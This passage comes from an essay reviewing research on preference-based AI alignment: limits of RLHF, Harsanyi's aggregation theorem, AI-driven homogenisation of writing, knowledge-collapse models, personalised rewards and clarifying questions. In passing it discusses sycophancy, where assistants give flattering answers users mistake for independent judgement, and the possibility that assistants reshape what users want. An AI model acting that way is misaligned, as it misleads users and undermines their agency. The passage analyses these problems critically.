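Preferences can also change in response to what is available. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum on how people adapt their wishes to their circumstances. A person who has only received one-sided answers may not miss the other side. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people form preferences partly through their interactions with AI systems. If so, high satisfaction does not show whether an assistant respects its users' agency or has changed what they want.

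A defender of preferences can reply that the goal should be informed preferences, or what users would want if they knew more and thought for longer. This would discount the preferences of people who like a sycophantic answer only because they mistake it for an independent judgement. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept it as a partial solution, but it doesn't help when someone's values change without their becoming better informed. It also gives some power back to the developer, who has to estimate what a better-informed user would choose.

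Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think reward learning can still work well for narrow tasks such as travel planning or maths homework, where people know how to weigh time against comfort, or correctness against length. They also think researchers misdescribe RLHF, because when a contractor judges which answer is more helpful or truthful, the choice is evidence about a standard and may be weak evidence of what the contractor would want as a user.

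Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that general-purpose assistants be held to the standard of a good assistant, one that doesn't presume to know what a person wants. It helps them make an informed decision when a choice is hard, without pretending that one option is clearly best. It also avoids manipulating them and respects other people's interests. On the income question, this standard would favour explaining the trade-offs between policies over repeating the raters' favourite. It would not require an assistant to give several jokes when a user asks for one.

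They want the people affected to negotiate these standards, so that a developer cannot impose its own. The proposal is weakest here, because they don't explain how people who disagree about abortion would agree on what a good assistant should tell them about it.

### Whether preferences can be added up

Even if each person's preferences were a perfect guide to their welfare, an assistant that gives everyone the same kind of answer would need some way to combine them. AI researchers who favour aggregation often rely on a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Suppose that every person, and the AI system too, follows the standard axioms of rational choice under uncertainty, and that they share the same beliefs about the facts. Suppose also that the system prefers one outcome to another whenever everybody does. The system must then rank outcomes by a weighted sum:

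U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

Here Uᵢ(x) is the value of outcome x to person i, and wᵢ is that person's fixed weight. Harsanyi argued for equal weights, reasoning that a decision-maker who might turn out to be anyone should treat each person's position as equally likely.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that people may be unable to rank some options, and that the sum needs a scale for comparing one person's gain with another's loss, which the theorem doesn't provide. They also recommend other rules in some cases, such as giving more weight to the people a harmful answer would affect most.

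A supporter of Harsanyi's theorem has their own reasons to object to current preference training. In the college admissions example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a standard reward model learns to leave out information about a grant for poorer students. Maximizing a weighted sum of users' utilities would mean including it.

The theorem also concerns outcomes for a whole society, whereas a rater only compares two answers. A person can want the best available story idea for themselves and also want to live among people who write different stories, but they can't express that second preference by choosing between two answers.

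### When each writer gains and the group loses

*Generative AI Enhances Individual Creativity but Reduces the Collective Diversity of Novel Content* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) describes an online experiment in which some participants received ideas from a language model before they wrote a short story. Readers judged the stories written with AI ideas more creative, better written and more enjoyable, especially when the writer was less creative to begin with. But those stories were also more similar to each other than the stories people wrote alone.

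Padmakumar and He (2024), in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, had people write argumentative essays alone, with GPT-3, or with InstructGPT. Essays by different people became more alike with InstructGPT but not with GPT-3. Most of the effect came from InstructGPT's text, and the writers' own text did not become less varied. This is some evidence that InstructGPT's additional training was responsible, although that training used sample answers as well as preferences.

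Individual choices don't prevent the loss. Suppose 100 writers are contributing to a collection, and each one who uses an AI idea makes their own story worth 1 point more to them but makes the collection slightly duller, by 0.02 points for each of the other 99. If all 100 use AI ideas, each gains 1 point from their own and loses 1.98 from everyone else's, so everyone ends up 0.98 points worse off. Any writer who stopped while the others continued would lose a further point.

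Better information wouldn't help these writers, since each already judges their own interest correctly. The problem therefore differs from sycophancy, where a user may misjudge an answer's value. The size of the loss is also unknown. Someone who reads a single story loses nothing if it resembles a thousand others, and neither experiment measured how much the similarity harmed readers.

*Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) argues that similar output becomes a problem when a few AI systems supply much of what people know, because the topics and views those systems mention influence what the public considers important. Writers can spread the effect without publishing any AI text. *RAG Collapse* (2026) gives the example of someone who asks ChatGPT for a list of the best films and then writes an article about them. AI detectors would not flag the article because the writer worded it, even though ChatGPT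 chose the films. Writers who rely on Google's top results do something similar, though AI makes such articles much cheaper to produce.

### The research behind "knowledge collapse"

In October 2026, *AI chatbots are slowly choking humanity* (Cawley, 2026), a report for the technology site TechRadar, warned that a "vicious cycle" could cause global knowledge collapse. A week earlier, the University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) had warned of the same danger while publicising Wright and colleagues' study of factual claims. That study did not observe a collapse, and the researchers present the rising variety of models' claims as evidence against the pessimistic view. The prediction of collapse comes from theoretical models.

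*AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson, 2024) describes a community whose members can learn by traditional methods or from a cheaper AI system that mostly gives them the central, common part of what there is to know. Each person chooses according to their own payoff, but what they learn also becomes public. Peterson estimates public knowledge from the 100 most recent contributions and measures its distance from the truth. In the default version, a 20 percent discount on AI content leaves public beliefs 2.3 times further from the truth than they would be with no discount.

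In this model, answers can do harm without being false. The Decoder quotes Peterson's example of a user who asks what causes inflation and is told "monetary policy", which isn't made up but leaves out other causes. The figure of 2.3 depends on the model's settings and is not an estimate for any real society. People in the model can look for unusual knowledge if they think it is worth the effort, so the outcome depends on whether they recognise its value.

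Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) reach a similar conclusion through a different argument in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*. In their model, a good decision needs general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of the particular case, such as a patient's symptoms. When people study their own case, they also add a little to the general knowledge that everyone will use later, but they ignore this benefit to others when deciding how much to study. An AI system that gives good advice about the particular case improves their decisions today but gives them less reason to study.

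General knowledge then changes from one generation to the next according to

1/X′ = 1/(X + L) + Σ²

X is the accuracy of the general knowledge that a generation inherits, L is what its own study adds, and X′ is what it passes on. Σ² measures how quickly changes in the world make old knowledge obsolete. Suppose Σ² is 1 and X is 0.5. If study adds 0.5, the next generation also inherits 0.5. If reliance on AI halves that addition to 0.25, the next generation inherits only 0.43. Facts about a particular case are less useful to people who understand less in general, so that generation has even less reason to study and adds even less.

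General knowledge falls to zero only if the AI advice is accurate enough and people's effort responds strongly to its rewards. In the model, an amount of effort e reduces a person's payoff by e^α/α, and a society with almost no general knowledge stays that way if α is below 1.25. At exactly 1.25, when effort is already low, halving the benefit of a little more study cuts effort to about a sixteenth. Real people may respond much less sharply. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026), an appraisal of the model, criticizes popular accounts for leaving out these conditions and treating a theoretical possibility as a confirmed prediction.

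The basic model also assumes that AI contributes no general knowledge, which is hard to reconcile with the protein design that Acemoglu and colleagues cite as a success. They show that some general knowledge survives if AI systems can generate useful new data. Their evidence that people contribute less is falling activity on Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions, and on parts of Wikipedia that ChatGPT can replace. These declines support one step of the argument but fall far short of a collapse in general knowledge.

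An assistant that gave less common answers would help in Peterson's model. It might make no difference in Acemoglu and colleagues' model, because an assistant could present every reasonable view and still leave people with little reason to study for themselves. The MIT Stone Center, which published the latter paper, summarises its main remedy as a temporary moratorium on agentic AI followed by a permanent cap on its accuracy. The cap would mean deliberately giving people worse advice, which is a far more serious restriction than adding a second viewpoint to an answer. A gentler option is to improve how people share what they learn, which always raises welfare in the paper's basic model and doesn't require anyone to give up good advice.

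### Giving each user their own reward

Personalisation seems to offer a way out, since the majority's taste need not decide what everyone sees. In one common design, a shared model measures the qualities of each answer, and a separate set of weights for each user records how much that person cares about them. Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, writes the reward of answer y to user i as

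rᵢ(x, y) = λᵢ · φ(x, y)

where φ(x, y) is the list of qualities and λᵢ the list of the user's weights. The reward is the sum of each quality times its weight.

One reply to someone in mourning might score 0.9 for religious comfort and 0.3 for practical help, while another scores 0.1 and 0.7. A user who gives these qualities weights of 2 and 1 would assign the replies rewards of 2.1 and 0.9, and a user with weights of 0 and 3 would assign them 0.9 and 2.1. Under the Bradley-Terry model, each user would choose the reply they reward more 77 percent of the time. If both users contributed equally to a single reward model, their preferences would cancel out and the two replies would get the same score.

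Because everyone shares φ, the system can learn about a new user from relatively few choices. But it needs records of who made each choice, and those people must be diverse enough. Kang proves that users' weights must together cover every quality that could change which answer is best. If nearly everyone in the data ignored religious comfort, their choices would hardly teach the model to recognise it. When the weights meet this condition, a simple learning method's total loss from poor recommendations stays below a fixed limit however long it runs; otherwise, the loss keeps growing for every method the proof covers. These results assume that each user has one clearly best answer to every prompt. Kang also reports that the experimental evidence is mixed, with ordinary reward models often doing as well as personalised ones or better.

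He and colleagues let users state the weights, so the developer doesn't have to guess them. Their method trains one model to read a list of weights placed before the prompt, so a person could ask for more humour or more concise answers without the developer training a new model. The list can include only qualities that the developer has a reward model for, so a user could ask for a wider range of viewpoints only if someone had first built a reward for it.

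The main objection is that personalisation can cater to people's differences while narrowing what each person sees. Joshi calls this a "filter bubble of one", and the PARETO ratings suggest that users would approve of it.

The narrowing matters more for politics than for length or tone, because it could leave people unaware of why others disagree with them. Personalisation might still help with the writers' problem, if different users got different story ideas. Having many systems instead of one also has some theoretical support. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues find in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* that replacing local systems with a single global one makes learning worse in at least one respect. But those local systems specialise in a topic or a community and are not tuned to please one person.

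### Asking users what they want

An assistant can also ask users what they want instead of guessing. Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026) study this choice in *When to Ask a Question*. People leave details out of their requests to save time, and a model that fills them in from common tastes favours the majority and makes its answers more alike in those details. Asking corrects this but takes effort, so Park and colleagues measure a user's benefit as the number of details that matter, minus the number of questions asked and the number of details the model gets wrong.

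Suppose a holiday plan has ten details. Sixty percent of users lean towards museums and 40 percent towards restaurants, and each user has a 10 percent chance of departing from their group's taste on each detail. The table gives the average benefit when the assistant makes the best possible guesses.

| Questions asked | Museum group | Restaurant group | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.0 | 1.0 | 5.8 |
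| 1 | 7.4 | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| 2 | 7.1 | 6.0 | 6.7 |

If the assistant asks no questions, everybody gets the museum plan. Asking one question makes users better off on average and removes the gap between the groups, although it makes the majority worse off. A second question does more harm than good, and when the two replies conflict, the assistant defaults to the majority's taste. The best number of questions can be higher if developers care about inequality as well as the average.

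Asking users about their taste still leads to a plan that fits them, so on politics it could produce the same filter bubble as other personalisation. An assistant could instead ask how much variety the user wants, for example whether they want one recommendation or the main alternatives with the case for each. This respects autonomy better than inferring the answer from past choices, because the user knows what they are deciding. It wouldn't solve the problem of the 100 writers, because each would still have a reason to ask for the most appealing idea. Many people will also skip the question, so the developer will have to choose a default for them.
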